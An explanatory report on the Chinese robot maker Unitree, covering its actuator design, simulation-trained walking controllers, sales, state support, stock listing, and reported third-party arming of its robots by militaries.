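# Unitree Robotics and China's embodied AI push

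## What does Unitree make, and why are its robots so cheap?

Unitree Robotics (宇树科技) is a Chinese company that designs and builds walking robots, both quadrupeds, often called robot dogs, and humanoids. Wang Xingxing, an engineer then aged 26, founded the company in Hangzhou in August 2016. It now sells more quadrupeds than any other firm and is one of the two largest makers of humanoids. Since August 2026 its shares have traded on the STAR Market, the Shanghai Stock Exchange's board for technology companies.

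Unitree works in what Chinese policy documents call 具身智能, or embodied AI, which senses and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a robot. China's government wants the country to lead in this field, and Unitree has become a public symbol of that ambition. It has also become a security concern abroad. Chinese soldiers have used armed Unitree robots in exercises, security researchers have found ways to hack the company's robots, and in 2026 the United States restricted future models. Unitree's low prices make all this more important because they allow its robots to spread widely.

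### From a student project to a product line

Wang was building walking robots well before there was a market for them. As a first-year student at Zhejiang Sci-Tech University, he made a small two-legged robot from about 200 yuan (roughly $30) of parts. For his master's degree at Shanghai University, he spent around 20,000 yuan on XDog, an electric four-legged robot with motor drive boards he designed himself. XDog became popular online and attracted buyers and investors. Wang graduated in 2016, took a job at the drone maker DJI, left after two months and registered Unitree on 26 August. The firm started in a 50-square-metre office and sometimes struggled to pay its staff in its first three years.

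Unitree's Go1, a four-legged robot released in 2021, was cheap enough for hobbyists and small laboratories. The Go2 followed in 2023 at $1,600. Unitree then moved into humanoids with the full-sized H1 in August 2023 and the smaller G1 in 2024. The G1 is about 1.27 metres tall, weighs about 35 kilograms and runs for roughly two hours on a battery. Its successor, the G1+, costs 95,000 yuan in China, according to TechNode's *Unitree launches upgraded G1+ humanoid robot with six major upgrades* (2026).

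| Robot | Type | On sale from | Entry price at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Dynamics Spot | Quadruped | 2020 | $74,500 |
| Unitree Go1 | Quadruped | 2021 | $2,700 |
| Unitree Go2 | Quadruped | 2023 | $1,600 |
| Unitree H1 | Humanoid | 2023 | about $90,000 |
| Unitree G1 | Humanoid | 2024 | about $16,000 |
| Unitree R1 | Humanoid | 2025 | $5,900 |
| Unitree G1+ | Humanoid | 2026 | 95,000 yuan (about $14,000) |

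Comparing the Go2's price with that of Spot, the best-known American quadruped, makes Unitree look somewhat cheaper than it is. Spot is a larger machine for industrial inspection, while a Go2 at the entry price is closer to a sophisticated toy. Unitree's nearer equivalent is its industrial B series, which it lists in the United States at just under $100,000, so the huge price gap applies to its smaller robots. In 2026 Unitree also showed the GD01, which *The Robots Cometh* (Campbell, 2026) describes as a nine-foot, half-ton machine that carries a pilot in its torso and walks on two legs or four.

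### The low-geared joint

Each joint has its own actuator, which consists of a motor, gearing and the electronics that control them. A motor small enough to fit in a leg spins fast but produces little torque, or turning force, while a knee has to move fairly slowly and push hard. Gears trade speed for torque. With a gear ratio of *n*, the motor turns *n* times for each turn of the joint, and the joint receives *n* times the motor's torque, less friction. Designers who want a strong joint from a small motor therefore choose a large *n*. Industrial robot arms commonly use ratios of around 100.

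The drawback is inertia. If the rotor, the spinning part of the motor, has moment of inertia *J* and the joint turns at speed ω, the rotor turns at *n*ω and has kinetic energy ½*J*(*n*ω)², or ½(*n*²*J*)ω². Anything that pushes on the joint from outside therefore has to move an inertia of *n*²*J*. A gear ratio of 6 multiplies the rotor's effective inertia by 36, and a ratio of 100 multiplies it by 10,000.

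That is tolerable in an arm bolted to a factory floor, but a running robot strikes the ground several times a second, and every impact pushes the knee to bend. At a gear ratio of 100, the rotor acts as a heavy flywheel that cannot speed up in the few milliseconds available, so the shock passes into the gear teeth and the body. The knee bends more easily at a ratio of 6, and the motor can resist the movement smoothly, much like a spring and damper.

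Low gearing also lets the robot estimate force without a force sensor. A motor's torque is proportional to the current through it, so the torque at the joint is roughly *n* × *k* × *i*, where *n* is the gear ratio, *k* is a constant of the motor and *i* is the current. This estimate ignores gear friction and the torque that accelerates the rotor. Both errors are small at a ratio of 6, but at 100 they can mask the torque from a foot touching the ground. The electronics already have to measure current to run the motor, so the robot can detect contact with no extra parts.

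A lower gear ratio requires more torque from the motor. Halving the ratio while keeping the same torque at the joint doubles the current and quadruples the heat in the windings, because heat rises with the square of the current. Wide, flat motors help because they produce more torque per unit of current. Each of the Go1's 12 actuators peaks at 23.7 newton-metres, which at a ratio of 6 would require about 4 newton-metres from the motor itself. The G1's knees peak at 90 to 120 newton-metres. Heat is still a limit, and the G1+ upgrades that TechNode lists include less heat at the same torque and a 110% rise in peak shoulder and waist torque.

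### American research, Chinese manufacturing

Unitree did not originate this approach. In August 2026, Michael Martina of Reuters traced much of it to university research that the US military paid for. Between 2010 and 2020, the Army funded a robotics alliance of universities, companies and government laboratories. In 2016, University of Pennsylvania researchers, including Gavin Kenneally, removed heavy central gearboxes and put the motors in the legs, which helped the robot sense and respond to terrain. They drew on work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In 2019, the MIT laboratory presented Mini Cheetah, a small quadruped that could do backflips. Ben Katz had described its actuators in a master's thesis some months earlier, and within six months of the thesis's publication he found Chinese companies selling copies online.

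Wang's 2016 thesis cited the Pennsylvania paper and credited MIT's "pioneering" work on earlier Cheetah robots, so he knew the principles before Mini Cheetah existed. The more serious allegation concerns Unitree's later Go series. Katz told Reuters that its dimensions matched Mini Cheetah's almost "to the millimeter", and Joao Ramos, who worked in the same laboratory, said Unitree had copied the shape, structure and design. Unitree's website says the company "independently developed" its motors, gear reducers and controllers. These accounts can be reconciled, because a firm can take a published layout and still have to work out how to build it reliably in the thousands. Ramos gave Unitree full credit for that part. According to Martina, Unitree did nothing underhanded, since the laboratories had published their findings openly.

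Unitree sold 18,000 quadrupeds in 2025 alone, which spreads the cost of design and tooling over far more machines than its American competitors have sold. Access to the research cannot explain its low prices, because American firms had read the same papers. Katz chose not to manufacture the actuators because he expected no market for them. Kenneally started Ghost Robotics, which has shipped about 1,000 of its rugged Vision 60 robots in all, mostly to military and government customers, and sells them for upwards of $165,000 each.

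Unitree also makes many of its own parts. The March 2026 draft of its prospectus, in an English translation by saranormous (2026), lists joint modules, robot hands and sensors among its products alongside complete robots. In-house production matters most for actuators, because a G1 contains 23 to 43 of them and an outside supplier would add its profit to each one. Unitree's suppliers are close by, since makers of motors, gears and other components cluster around Hangzhou. China also dominates the refining of the minerals used in motor magnets. Ghost Robotics bought its motors from China until about 2024 and, according to Martina, still finds Chinese magnets hard to avoid.

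Unitree's accounts indicate that it sells its robots for more than they cost to make, whereas Chinese manufacturers in other industries have sold below cost to gain market share. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making the goods, was about 44% in 2022 and 2023 and 56% in 2024, in saranormous's translation. In 2025 it reached 60.13% in the core business, according to Global Times' *Unitree Robotics kicks off STAR market IPO pricing*. State support may lower some of the costs behind those figures, but margins this high leave Unitree room to cut prices further.

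### Learning to walk in simulation

A robot with good actuators still needs software to control each joint many times a second. Engineers used to write most of this software by hand, using equations of balance. Now they usually use reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Unitree named reinforcement learning as a research priority in August 2026, alongside large AI models, its own core components and high-performance actuators, according to DIGITIMES's *Unitree CEO eyes embodied AI and robot expansion* (2026).

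The controller is typically a small neural network. Around 50 times a second, it takes in the angle and speed of every joint, the tilt and rotation of the body, and the speed and direction the operator has asked for. It then outputs a target angle for each joint. A simpler and much faster loop converts each target into torque. The motor pulls harder the further the joint is from its target, with a damping term to prevent overshoot.

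Training starts in a physics simulator, with thousands of copies of the robot running at once. At first the network's outputs are close to random and the copies fall over. At every step, each copy earns reward for matching the requested speed and staying upright, and loses some for wasted energy, jerky movement and falls. The training algorithm adjusts the network to make actions that led to a higher total reward more likely, then runs the copies again. Falls in the simulator don't damage hardware, and the simulator runs far faster than real time, so a few hours of computing can replace a very long period of practice on a real robot. For a dance or a kick, the reward measures how closely the robot follows a recording of a human performer.

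A controller trained in one simulated world may well fail in the real one, where floors are slippery, motors respond late and battery voltage drops. Engineers therefore randomly vary friction, body weight, motor strength and delay in the simulation, and shove the simulated robot as it walks, so that only a controller that copes with the whole range scores well. Unitree's public example code adds a check in a second simulator, with a different physics engine, before an engineer copies the trained network onto the robot. Low gearing also helps because it reduces friction in the actuator, which then behaves much as the simulator's simple equations predict.

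In August 2026 Unitree introduced a humanoid called "Superman", which it says can run at up to 12.66 metres per second, slightly faster than Usain Bolt at his peak, and jump 2 metres from a standstill. TechNode's *Unitree says its new humanoid reaches 12.66 m/s and jumps 2 meters* (2026) notes that the company gave no detailed test protocol covering payload, running surface or repeatability, and that the figures do not mean the robot is in commercial production.

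But running suits this kind of training unusually well, because speed is easy to score and the robot mainly needs information about its own body. Clearing a kitchen table involves unfamiliar objects of unknown weight and slipperiness, and there is no obvious way to score progress. Unitree has put robots into car factories and uses some for simple testing in its own plants, but Wang conceded in China Daily's *Unitree bets on 'self-evolving' AI to accelerate robot revolution* (2026) that the company had held back from large-scale deployment because the robots lacked the efficiency and general ability to compete with people.

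Public appearances can make these robots seem more autonomous than they are. Some of the best-known G1s, including "Edward Warchocki" in Poland and "Rizzbot" in the United States, are controlled remotely by a person (teleoperated) when they interact with crowds. A video of such a robot bantering with passers-by is decent evidence about its balance and motors, but not about whether it understood anything.

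### Who buys them

Unitree's revenue rose from 159 million yuan in 2023 to 393 million in 2024 and 1.70 billion in 2025, according to the final prospectus as reported in China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector*. Growth slowed in the first nine months of 2026, when revenue rose 56% from a year earlier to 1.82 billion yuan (Chen, 2026, *Unitree Robotics posts 56% revenue growth in first nine months of 2026*).

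Over the three years to 2025, the company sold 33,294 quadrupeds and 5,632 humanoids. It shipped more than 5,500 of the humanoids in 2025, which leaves at most about 130 for the previous two years. The humanoid business that made Unitree famous was thus barely a year old when the company applied to list its shares. According to Global Times, humanoids grew from 1.88% of revenue in 2023 to about 52% in 2025, when they brought in 868 million yuan. That is roughly 158,000 yuan, or $22,000, per robot, well above the G1's advertised price, presumably because many customers buy larger models or the EDU editions, which they can program themselves. If humanoids earn the same 60% margin as the business as a whole, an average one costs Unitree about $9,000 to make.

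Most buyers want a humanoid for research or teaching. Unitree said in its answers to the stock exchange's questions before the listing that research and education customers provided 73.6% of humanoid revenue in the first nine months of 2025, and industrial uses only 9.0%. A university that buys a G1 to test its own software does not need the robot to do practical work yet. These sales are profitable, but they provide little evidence that factories or households will want humanoids in large numbers.

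Sources disagree on whether Unitree led the humanoid market in 2025. In January 2026, TechNode (2026) reported that the research firm Omdia had ranked Unitree second with 4,200 units, behind its Shanghai rival AgiBot with 5,168. Unitree then announced its own figure of more than 5,500, which would put it ahead. That was well above the estimates of several research firms, according to Gasgoo's *Annual Champion Changes Hands?* By June, Fortune (2026) was citing Omdia figures of more than 5,000 units for each company. Unitree's number probably deserves more weight than Omdia's early estimate because it appears in a prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk, though AgiBot's total has not had the same scrutiny.

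The ranking is clearer for 2026. Counterpoint Research (2026) estimated that AgiBot shipped about 9,700 humanoids in the first half of the year, 43% of a world total of just over 22,000, while Unitree shipped more than 7,000, or 31%. TechNode (2026) published a different count in August, with lower totals for the two companies (8,400 and 5,900) but nearly identical shares. The gap narrowed in the third quarter, when AgiBot had 28.8% and Unitree 26.1%, according to the Counterpoint figures in Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026).

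The two half-year counts disagree much more about what the robots are for. In the count TechNode reported, industrial and commercial applications made up over 70% of shipments. Counterpoint Research attributed more than 60% to entertainment, performance, research and the production of training data, with 13% in manufacturing and 5% in warehousing and logistics. The most likely explanation is that "commercial" in the first count includes robots that people rent for shows. Counterpoint's narrower categories give a better picture of how little ordinary work humanoids do so far.

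Industrial models made up about 40% of the roughly 35,000 quadruped robots shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, according to Counterpoint figures in Yicai Global's *Industrial-Grade Robodogs Make Up 40% of Global Shipments in First Half*. Unitree's lead in quadrupeds comes from its small, cheap machines. It had 37% of the overall market, more than twice the share of the next firm, but ranked fourth in the industrial segment, with 18%.

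### Wang's forecasts

Speaking to Campbell for an article published in July 2026, Wang said humanoids would be generally useful once they reached a "ChatGPT moment", which he defined as a robot carrying out 80% of the voice commands it receives in a setting that is 80% unfamiliar to it. He expected this to take two to ten years, and repeated that range in August. By October he had cut it to one or two years, according to China Daily's *Unitree chief says humanoid AI's 'ChatGPT moment' arriving in 1-2 yrs* (2026).

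Progress in general-purpose AI changed his mind. Wang pointed to OpenAI's GPT-6, which Unitree was trying out on various robots with what he called very good results, and suggested that its successor might remove the remaining bottlenecks. He said his biggest mistake of the past decade had been "not believing in AI enough". His view has some merit, because a model that can interpret an instruction and plan the steps supplies much of what a walking controller lacks. Yet he gave no success rates, and he now runs a listed company whose share price depends partly on such expectations. His test is also loose, since it doesn't specify which commands count, how long the robot may take or how to measure 80% unfamiliarity. Even in October he said that robots still needed to become more general and more efficient before large-scale use, and he gave "the next few years" as the timeframe.

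## How much does Unitree owe to the Chinese state?

The Chinese state has given Unitree publicity, investment and a quick route to the stock market. Cash subsidies seem to matter less. Unitree was well established before most of this help arrived. It had been selling quadrupeds for years when the industry ministry published its first humanoid plan in 2023, although robotics in general had been a national priority since 2015.

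### What the state has promised

The 2023 plan was the Chinese government's *人形机器人创新发展指导意见*, or guiding opinions on humanoid robots. The government wanted China to be mass-producing humanoids and to have two or three globally influential companies by 2025. By 2027 it wanted a secure supply chain and an industry large enough to contribute to economic growth. It promised more investment in software, core components, complete robots and trial uses. It also promised to attract private capital through a state manufacturing fund, support laboratories and test centres, and help leading companies list their shares. The plan named no sums, so it probably mattered most as a signal to local governments and investors.

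Embodied AI entered the government work report, the premier's annual statement of priorities, in March 2025. In it, the government promised to "establish a mechanism to increase funding" for a group of future industries that also included quantum technology, biomanufacturing and 6G, according to the Chinese government's *Chinese robots show skills* (2025). The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 repeats that promise and adds that the state will share the risks. For embodied AI specifically, the government plans to coordinate the building of robot training sites, develop models that combine reasoning with movement control, improve core components and bring humanoids to market faster.

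The largest sum is in a national venture capital fund that China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, announced in March 2025. The central government put in 100 billion yuan ($14 billion), according to Caixin's *China Launches $14 Billion State Fund to Back Strategic Tech Industries* (2025), and hopes money from others will bring the total to 1 trillion yuan. *China to Invest 1 Trillion Yuan in Robotics and High-Tech Industries* (2025), a report by the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, overstates the commitment in its title. Robotics shares the fund with semiconductors, biotechnology and several other fields.

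This fund cannot have built Unitree either, because it opened on 26 December 2025, when the company was nine years old, profitable and three months away from filing for a listing. According to Xinhua's *China unveils national venture capital guidance fund to boost innovation* (2025), at least 70% of the fund's capital must go to seed-stage and early-stage companies, so Unitree's suppliers and future rivals are more likely to benefit than Unitree itself.

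City governments have made more direct commitments. In January 2024, Beijing registered a robot fund with a target of 10 billion yuan, according to the municipal government's *Beijing Accelerates Development of Its Humanoid Robotics Industry* (2024). Hangzhou, Unitree's home city, promised a fund of the same size, with at least 2 billion yuan in the first phase, in its municipal government's development plan for humanoids, *杭州市人形机器人产业发展规划（2024—2029 年）*. It also offered loan guarantees, interest subsidies and public computing power, and said it would encourage state-owned companies to try out robots on their premises.

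The Hangzhou plan names Unitree as one of three local companies whose robots the city wants to turn into international brands. Unitree had already succeeded by then, and the plan lists its share of the world quadruped market, given as over 60%, among the city's existing strengths.

In December 2025 the city went further and passed China's first local law on embodied AI robots. The law supports research, pilot testing, practical uses and access to data, according to the Hangzhou municipal government's *China's first local law to boost embodied AI robotics passed in Hangzhou* (2025). Companies can also test new technology under looser rules. Lawmakers visited Unitree and other firms during the drafting and revised clauses to suit the firms' needs, according to the Hangzhou municipal government's *China's first embodied AI robotics regulation takes effect in Hangzhou* (2026). Unitree therefore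 had some influence over the rules that now govern it.

The city valued its robotics industry's output at 15 billion yuan in 2023 and that of its "embodied AI industry cluster" at 106.8 billion in 2025. A wider definition probably explains much of this sevenfold rise.

### The galas and the meeting with Xi

The state broadcaster, CCTV, shows its Spring Festival Gala to hundreds of millions of people on the eve of the lunar new year. At the gala on 28 January 2025, 16 of Unitree's H1 humanoids in folk jackets performed the yangge, a traditional dance, while twirling handkerchiefs (BRICS Africa Channel, *Robots Ready to Serve Humans*, 2025). Choreographers had set the routine in advance, and the robots used laser scanners to keep their places on stage.

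Unitree's humanoids returned in February 2026 with another rehearsed routine, this time performing martial arts with swords, poles and nunchucks close to child performers. Fast kicks and jumps leave a robot far less time to recover its balance than a walking dance does, so the hardware and controllers had clearly improved in a year.

Domestic orders surged after the 2025 gala. In its listing documents, Unitree attributed this to "increased nationwide brand recognition" and to policy support for AI and robotics, according to Kharon, an American firm that researches sanctions and security risks. The gala doesn't fully explain that year's leap in humanoid sales, because 2025 was also the first full year on sale for the much cheaper G1, and Unitree said advances in AI had increased demand from researchers. Still, prime-time exposure on state television may be the most valuable help the company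 has had, though its accounts don't list it as a subsidy.

Three weeks after the dance, Xi Jinping met the heads of leading private companies in Beijing. *Unitree, famous for its dancing robots, surges by 460%* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Wang attended alongside Jack Ma of Alibaba, Wang Chuanfu of the carmaker BYD and Liang Wenfeng of the AI company DeepSeek. Unitree's Wang was one of six entrepreneurs who spoke. The invitation brought no money, but Chinese banks, investors and local officials pay close attention to whom the president meets.

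### The listing

The Shanghai Stock Exchange accepted Unitree's listing application on 20 March 2026, and its listing committee approved it on 1 June, 73 days later. The securities regulator gave its consent on 2 July. China Daily's *Unitree IPO a boost to robotics sector* (2026) calls this the fastest review under the STAR Market's pre-review mechanism. That mechanism lets the exchange examine an application privately before the company files it publicly, so the 73 days exclude the private examination.

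Even so, the speed looks like official favour. The industry ministry promised in 2023 to help leading humanoid companies list. But an investor said in March that some robot makers would fail to win approval, according to Caixin's *Unitree Robotics Files for $608 Million STAR Market IPO* (2026).

Unitree sold 40.45 million new shares, 10% of the enlarged company, at 150.80 yuan each. This raised 6.1 billion yuan (about $900 million) and valued the company at about 61 billion yuan ($9 billion), according to Reuters' *Humanoid robot maker Unitree targets $9b valuation in Shanghai IPO* (2026). Private investors had valued it at 12.7 billion yuan in June 2025. Unitree had originally sought only 4.2 billion yuan, for its research projects and a new factory. Institutions bid for more than 2,700 times the shares initially set aside for them, China Daily reported.

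On 19 August, the first day of trading, the shares closed more than 460% above the offer price. Gordon put the company's value at around $66 billion, but a 460% rise from $9 billion gives only about $51 billion. Even the lower figure is about 200 times Unitree's 2025 revenue and well above the $39 billion at which investors valued Figure AI, the most valuable American robotics company, in September 2025. Yet in the first quarter of 2026, although revenue rose 68.5%, Unitree's profit before one-off items fell 52.6% to 40.3 million yuan, as it spent more on research and marketing.

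First-day jumps like this are common in China because regulators keep offer prices low to protect small investors. The memory-chip maker CXMT also rose 460% on its debut in July. Unitree received 6.1 billion yuan for shares worth about 34 billion by the close, and the difference went to the investors who got them in the offering.

Most of the well-known shareholders are private. They include Meituan, Tencent, Alibaba, Ant Group, BYD and the venture capital firm HongShan, and DeepSeek bought shares in the offering. State-backed funds from Shanghai and Beijing had also invested, according to the Hangzhou municipal government's *Unitree Robotics files for IPO on Shanghai stock market*, as had the venture arm of China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company. None of them can outvote Wang, who before the offering controlled about 35% of the shares but nearly 69% of the votes, because some of his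 shares carry extra voting rights. The state can still put pressure on Unitree, as on any Chinese company, through regulators, licences and the Communist Party.

### Subsidies or paying customers?

John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the US House of Representatives' select committee on China, sees Unitree as a product of state money. In June 2026 he accused it of benefiting from "generous state subsidies" and threatening to bankrupt American competitors, Campbell reported. The rival account is that private investors, good engineering and paying customers built the company.

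Unitree's high margins are some evidence against Moolenaar's claim that it uses subsidies to undercut its rivals, since a firm doing that would normally earn little on each sale. Its gross margin on humanoids was 62.9% in the first nine months of 2025, according to Caixin.

Grants do not explain Unitree's profits either. Chinese companies also report profit without one-off items, which under securities rules include most government grants. Unitree's net profit for 2025 was 278 million yuan, or 591 million without one-off items. One-off costs, probably mostly share awards to staff, therefore exceeded any one-off grants by more than 300 million yuan. The second figure can still include regular support that follows fixed rules, such as tax refunds on software, so it does not show that Unitree made its profit without any government help.

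Tax relief is broader, since any qualifying company can claim it, and harder to separate from ordinary business. China taxes the profits of certified high-technology companies at 15% instead of the usual 25%, and lets firms deduct more than they actually spend on research. This helps Unitree now because profitable firms keep more of their earnings to reinvest, but a low tax rate on profits does little for an unprofitable company.

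The prospectus shows little sign of a state rescue in the years it covers. Unitree lost 22.1 million yuan in 2022 and 11.2 million in 2023, but its assets exceeded its debts by more than $40 million at the end of both years, so losses of that size did not threaten its survival. The company was in danger earlier, when it sometimes struggled to pay its staff. The accounts start in 2022, so they don't show who kept it alive then.

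Foreign sales are weaker evidence for the private account than they first appear. Unitree earned 732 million yuan abroad in 2025, or 43.65% of its main-business revenue, and the Chinese state was not the customer. The American share of revenue was 13.3%, according to Reuters, which cites the prospectus, while Gordon gives 18%. These sales show that people outside China want the robots at the price Unitree charges. But Moolenaar's complaint is about that price, and one would expect it to be low if the state were paying part of the cost.

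His best evidence comes from Unitree's listing documents, in which, according to Kharon, the company credits "favorable policies" with giving Chinese robot makers "a significant advantage in production speed and cost control" over American ones. Such support can reach Unitree through cheaper parts from subsidised suppliers without appearing as a grant. Public money also pays for some of its sales, since research and education customers bring in most of its humanoid revenue and most Chinese universities are public.

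How much of Unitree's success the state explains therefore depends on which companies it is compared with. AgiBot and Unitree's other Chinese rivals have access to much the same tax rules, suppliers and city funds, so state support does little to explain why Unitree became one of the two largest humanoid makers. Its early work on low-cost actuators and long record of selling quadrupeds explain that better. Moolenaar has a stronger case when Unitree is compared with American companies, because Chinese firms as a group benefit from a supply base and a home market that the state has spent years building.

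Unitree also depends on foreign technology that Chinese policy has not yet replaced. *Embodied AI*, by the German think tank MERICS, says China's humanoid sector relies on chips and software from the American company Nvidia but is rapidly moving the rest of its hardware supply to China. Imported materials make up roughly 20% of Unitree's purchasing. Kharon linked one of Unitree's suppliers to Nvidia's Jetson computers, which process data inside the robot.

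### Too many robot makers

State enthusiasm has drawn many companies into the industry. In November 2025 Li Chao, a spokesperson for the National Development and Reform Commission, said China had more than 150 humanoid makers, over half of them start-ups or companies from other industries. Li warned that very similar products could flood the market and squeeze out research, and that the sector had to balance fast growth against the risk of a bubble. The commission launched the national venture capital fund a month later.

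The sector has kept growing since then, and investors have become keener. The day after the regulator approved Unitree's listing, more than 40 robot-related stocks rose by the maximum that Chinese exchanges allow in a day. Leju Robotics and Deep Robotics are seeking listings in mainland China, and AgiBot is planning one in Hong Kong.

The government has responded more with rules than with cuts in support. The new five-year plan calls for closer monitoring of production capacity and action against "vicious competition" across industry. In August 2026 the industry ministry proposed at least 100 standards for humanoids by 2028, including methods for testing their abilities, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). Common tests would help buyers tell useful robots from copies of other companies' products.

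Analysts at the bank HSBC doubt that demand will last long enough for that to help. In July they called the surge in shipments potentially "illusionary" and said it was unlikely to continue over the next one to two years unless the robots' AI improved significantly. Unitree is more exposed to that risk than it might seem from its profits, because laboratories and universities that have bought a humanoid have little reason to buy many more until the robots can do something new.

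## How did Unitree's robots come to carry weapons?

No public evidence shows that Unitree has armed a robot itself. In the documented cases, someone else seems to have mounted a weapon on the back of one of its ordinary robots. Both China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) and the American armed forces have done this. How the PLA got the robots is less clear. Unitree says it does not sell to the Chinese military, and no published record contradicts this.

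### The armed robots

The first case came in August 2022, when the Russian news agency RIA Novosti filmed a robot dog with a rocket launcher at Army-2022, a Moscow arms fair sponsored by the defence ministry. A black suit covered the robot, but social media users noticed that it closely resembled Unitree's Go1. Chen Li, a co-founder of Unitree, replied that all the company's products were for civilians and that it did not support military uses, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese robotic dog maker Unitree distances itself from Russian report* (2022). Unitree said it could not trace the robot and blamed resellers, a plausible explanation for a robot as cheap as the Go1.

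In September 2023, US Marines attached a rocket launcher to a Go1 during an exercise so they could fire it remotely, Martina reported. Kharon dates the test to November. Neither account includes a response from Unitree. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) cites the Thermonator, a robot dog with a flamethrower sold by an American company, as an example of American firms reselling Unitree's robots.

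The best-known footage comes from Golden Dragon 2024, a joint exercise by Chinese and Cambodian troops in Cambodia in May 2024. Reports differ on which Unitree model carried a rifle because the PLA brought robots of two sizes. Global Times' *PLA's robot dogs demonstrate capabilities at China-Cambodia joint drills* (2024), which draws on a CCTV report, distinguishes the two. The smaller robot weighed 15 kilograms and scouted the streets of a mock town. The larger one weighed more than 50 kilograms and carried a QBZ-95 assault rifle into a building where soldiers were playing terrorists.

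Those weights fit Unitree's Go2 and its industrial B1, and Martina also identifies the robot that fired as a modified B1. The confusion probably began with press coverage such as AOL's *Meet the Chinese army's latest weapon*, a reprinted Guardian article that gave the Go2's price right after describing the armed robot. It also noted that Unitree's name was visible on the robot's side and that the company denied selling to the Chinese military. Nobody has publicly identified who fitted the rifle, but it was presumably the PLA or one of its contractors. According to CNN (2024), a soldier steered the robot dog by remote control, so the footage is not evidence that the robot chose its own targets.

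Two more cases followed in 2025. In April the PLA released a video called "The Robot Dog's Time to Kill Has Come", in which a robot with a rifle on its back runs beside soldiers and hits a target. Kharon identifies it as a Go2 from a logo in a close-up. A Go2 would be very light for carrying a rifle, and Martina describes Go2s in Chinese footage only as accompanying troops, so this identification is less certain than in the Cambodian case. In July a vocational college in Chongqing posted pictures of two armed Unitree robots at a military training exercise. One carried a rifle, and the other fired a rocket across an athletics field. State media said students, staff and a military training team had developed the demonstration together.

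Unitree responded in August 2025 that it "has always been a civilian robotics company" and that third parties had made all the military modifications. It repeated the first point in September as it prepared to list its shares, according to Caixin's *Chinese Robot Startup Unitree Gears Up for Market Debut* (2025).

### The 2022 pledge

In October 2022 Unitree joined Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics and three other robot makers in an open letter against arming general-purpose robots. The companies promised not to weaponise their mobile robots or the software that controls them, and not to help others do so. They also promised to "carefully review our customers' intended applications" when possible, and to look for technical features that might reduce the risk. They said they did not object to existing technologies that governments use to defend themselves and enforce their laws. That exception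 is for established equipment, so it does not obviously cover a rifle on a B1.

The letter included no penalties or outside checks. Unitree signed it two months after admitting that it could not trace the robot in Moscow, so it already knew how little control it had over resold machines.

Technical controls would not help much. If a rifle has its own remote trigger, the robot's software detects only extra weight and recoil. A maker could disable a misused robot remotely, but only by keeping a permanent connection to every customer's machine, which would create a serious security risk. Contracts are also weak, because they bind only the first buyer.

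Makers have more control over the first sale. They can turn away customers who state a military purpose, drop distributors who supply armies, and refuse spare parts and repairs to anyone who arms a robot. Unitree seems to have missed at least one clear warning. In December 2022, two months after the pledge, North University of China stated in procurement documents that its Unitree purchase was for "weapon science and technology". The university has a long record of weapons research for the PLA. The phrase is the name of an academic discipline, so the robot may have gone only to a teaching laboratory. Even so, a company that reviewed its customers' intended uses should have asked about the purchase.

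### How close is Unitree to the PLA?

Unitree has denied selling to the Chinese military, and the public record is consistent with that. In 2025 it also told The Wire China that it had no business with military-affiliated parties. This broader claim is hard to reconcile with its university customers.

Unitree's silence about the details proves little either way. In March 2025 China tightened its rules on what people may publish about the armed forces. Austin Wang, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Kharon that Unitree could not legally disclose what it knew about the PLA's use of its robots.

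| Alleged link | Type of link | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| PLA units | Direct sale | No published record |
| Tianjin special police, 2021 | Direct sale, but to police | Procurement notices cited by the House committee |
| Harbin Institute of Technology, Nanjing University of Aeronautics, North University | Sale to a university with defence work | Procurement records reviewed by Kharon |
| Wuba, maker of the "robot wolf" | Shared partner | Press release and cooperation agreement |
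| Jianshe, an arms manufacturer | Alleged partnership | Online posts, one headed "Speculation" |
| Armed robots in Cambodia, Chongqing and the PLA's 2025 video | Use without the maker's known consent | Chinese footage and photographs |
| Armed robots in Moscow and with US Marines | Use without the maker's known consent | Press reports |

The university sales are the strongest evidence. Kharon examined procurement data from 2018 to May 2025 and found that at least eight of Unitree's university customers held licences for classified defence research and manufacturing. At least five were on American or Canadian export control lists. Harbin and Nanjing belong to the "Seven Sons of National Defence", universities that train people for the military and the arms industry. Tongji University, which has bid for PLA contracts, placed the largest order. It spent $1.15 million on Unitree products in March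 2025, including ten humanoids, and said they were for research and student training.

These records show that Unitree's robots reach institutions that also work for the PLA, but not that any particular robot went from a campus to a military unit. Tai Ming Cheung, who studies China's defence industry at the University of California San Diego, told Kharon that such universities serve as research hubs and are not usually involved in military production. The most likely benefit to the PLA is therefore research on Unitree's machines, though a university could also pass on the robots themselves.

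Unitree's connection to the "robot wolf" is much weaker. The wolf is a four-legged combat robot that can carry small missiles and grenade launchers. CCTV says it can identify and aim at targets by itself, but that a person decides whether to fire. In March 2026 Unitree and a Hangzhou company called Baweitong released a robot dog for scouting fires. A month earlier Baweitong had signed a cooperation agreement with Wuba, the wolf's maker, which belongs to a state-owned defence conglomerate. Kharon documented both ties, but neither shows that Unitree supplied parts, software or advice for the wolf.

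In May 2025 every Republican and Democrat on the House committee signed a letter asking three US agencies to investigate Unitree. The letter alleges "direct support" for the PLA, but its footnotes don't establish that. It bases its claim of a formal partnership with Jianshe, one of the companies behind the wolf, on posts on Weixin and Sohu. For a sale to Beihang University, it cites a tender result headed as a purchase of force-feedback gloves, though the tender may also have included a robot. The letter has better evidence of state support, including emergency funding that, according to a government document Kharon also reviewed, "brought it back to life" when Unitree faced collapse in 2017.

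Sun (2026), in *The Hidden System Turning Chinese Tech Companies into Military Suppliers*, offers an explanation in which Unitree need not have lied. Under military-civil fusion, China's policy of making civilian technology and research available to its military, a company can become useful to the PLA without receiving an order from it, by accepting tax breaks and official titles, selling to universities that want its products, and joining the committees that write technical standards. In November 2025 the industry ministry made Wang Xingxing vice chair of its new committee on humanoid standards. The other members include an institute of a state defence conglomerate and several of the Seven Sons.

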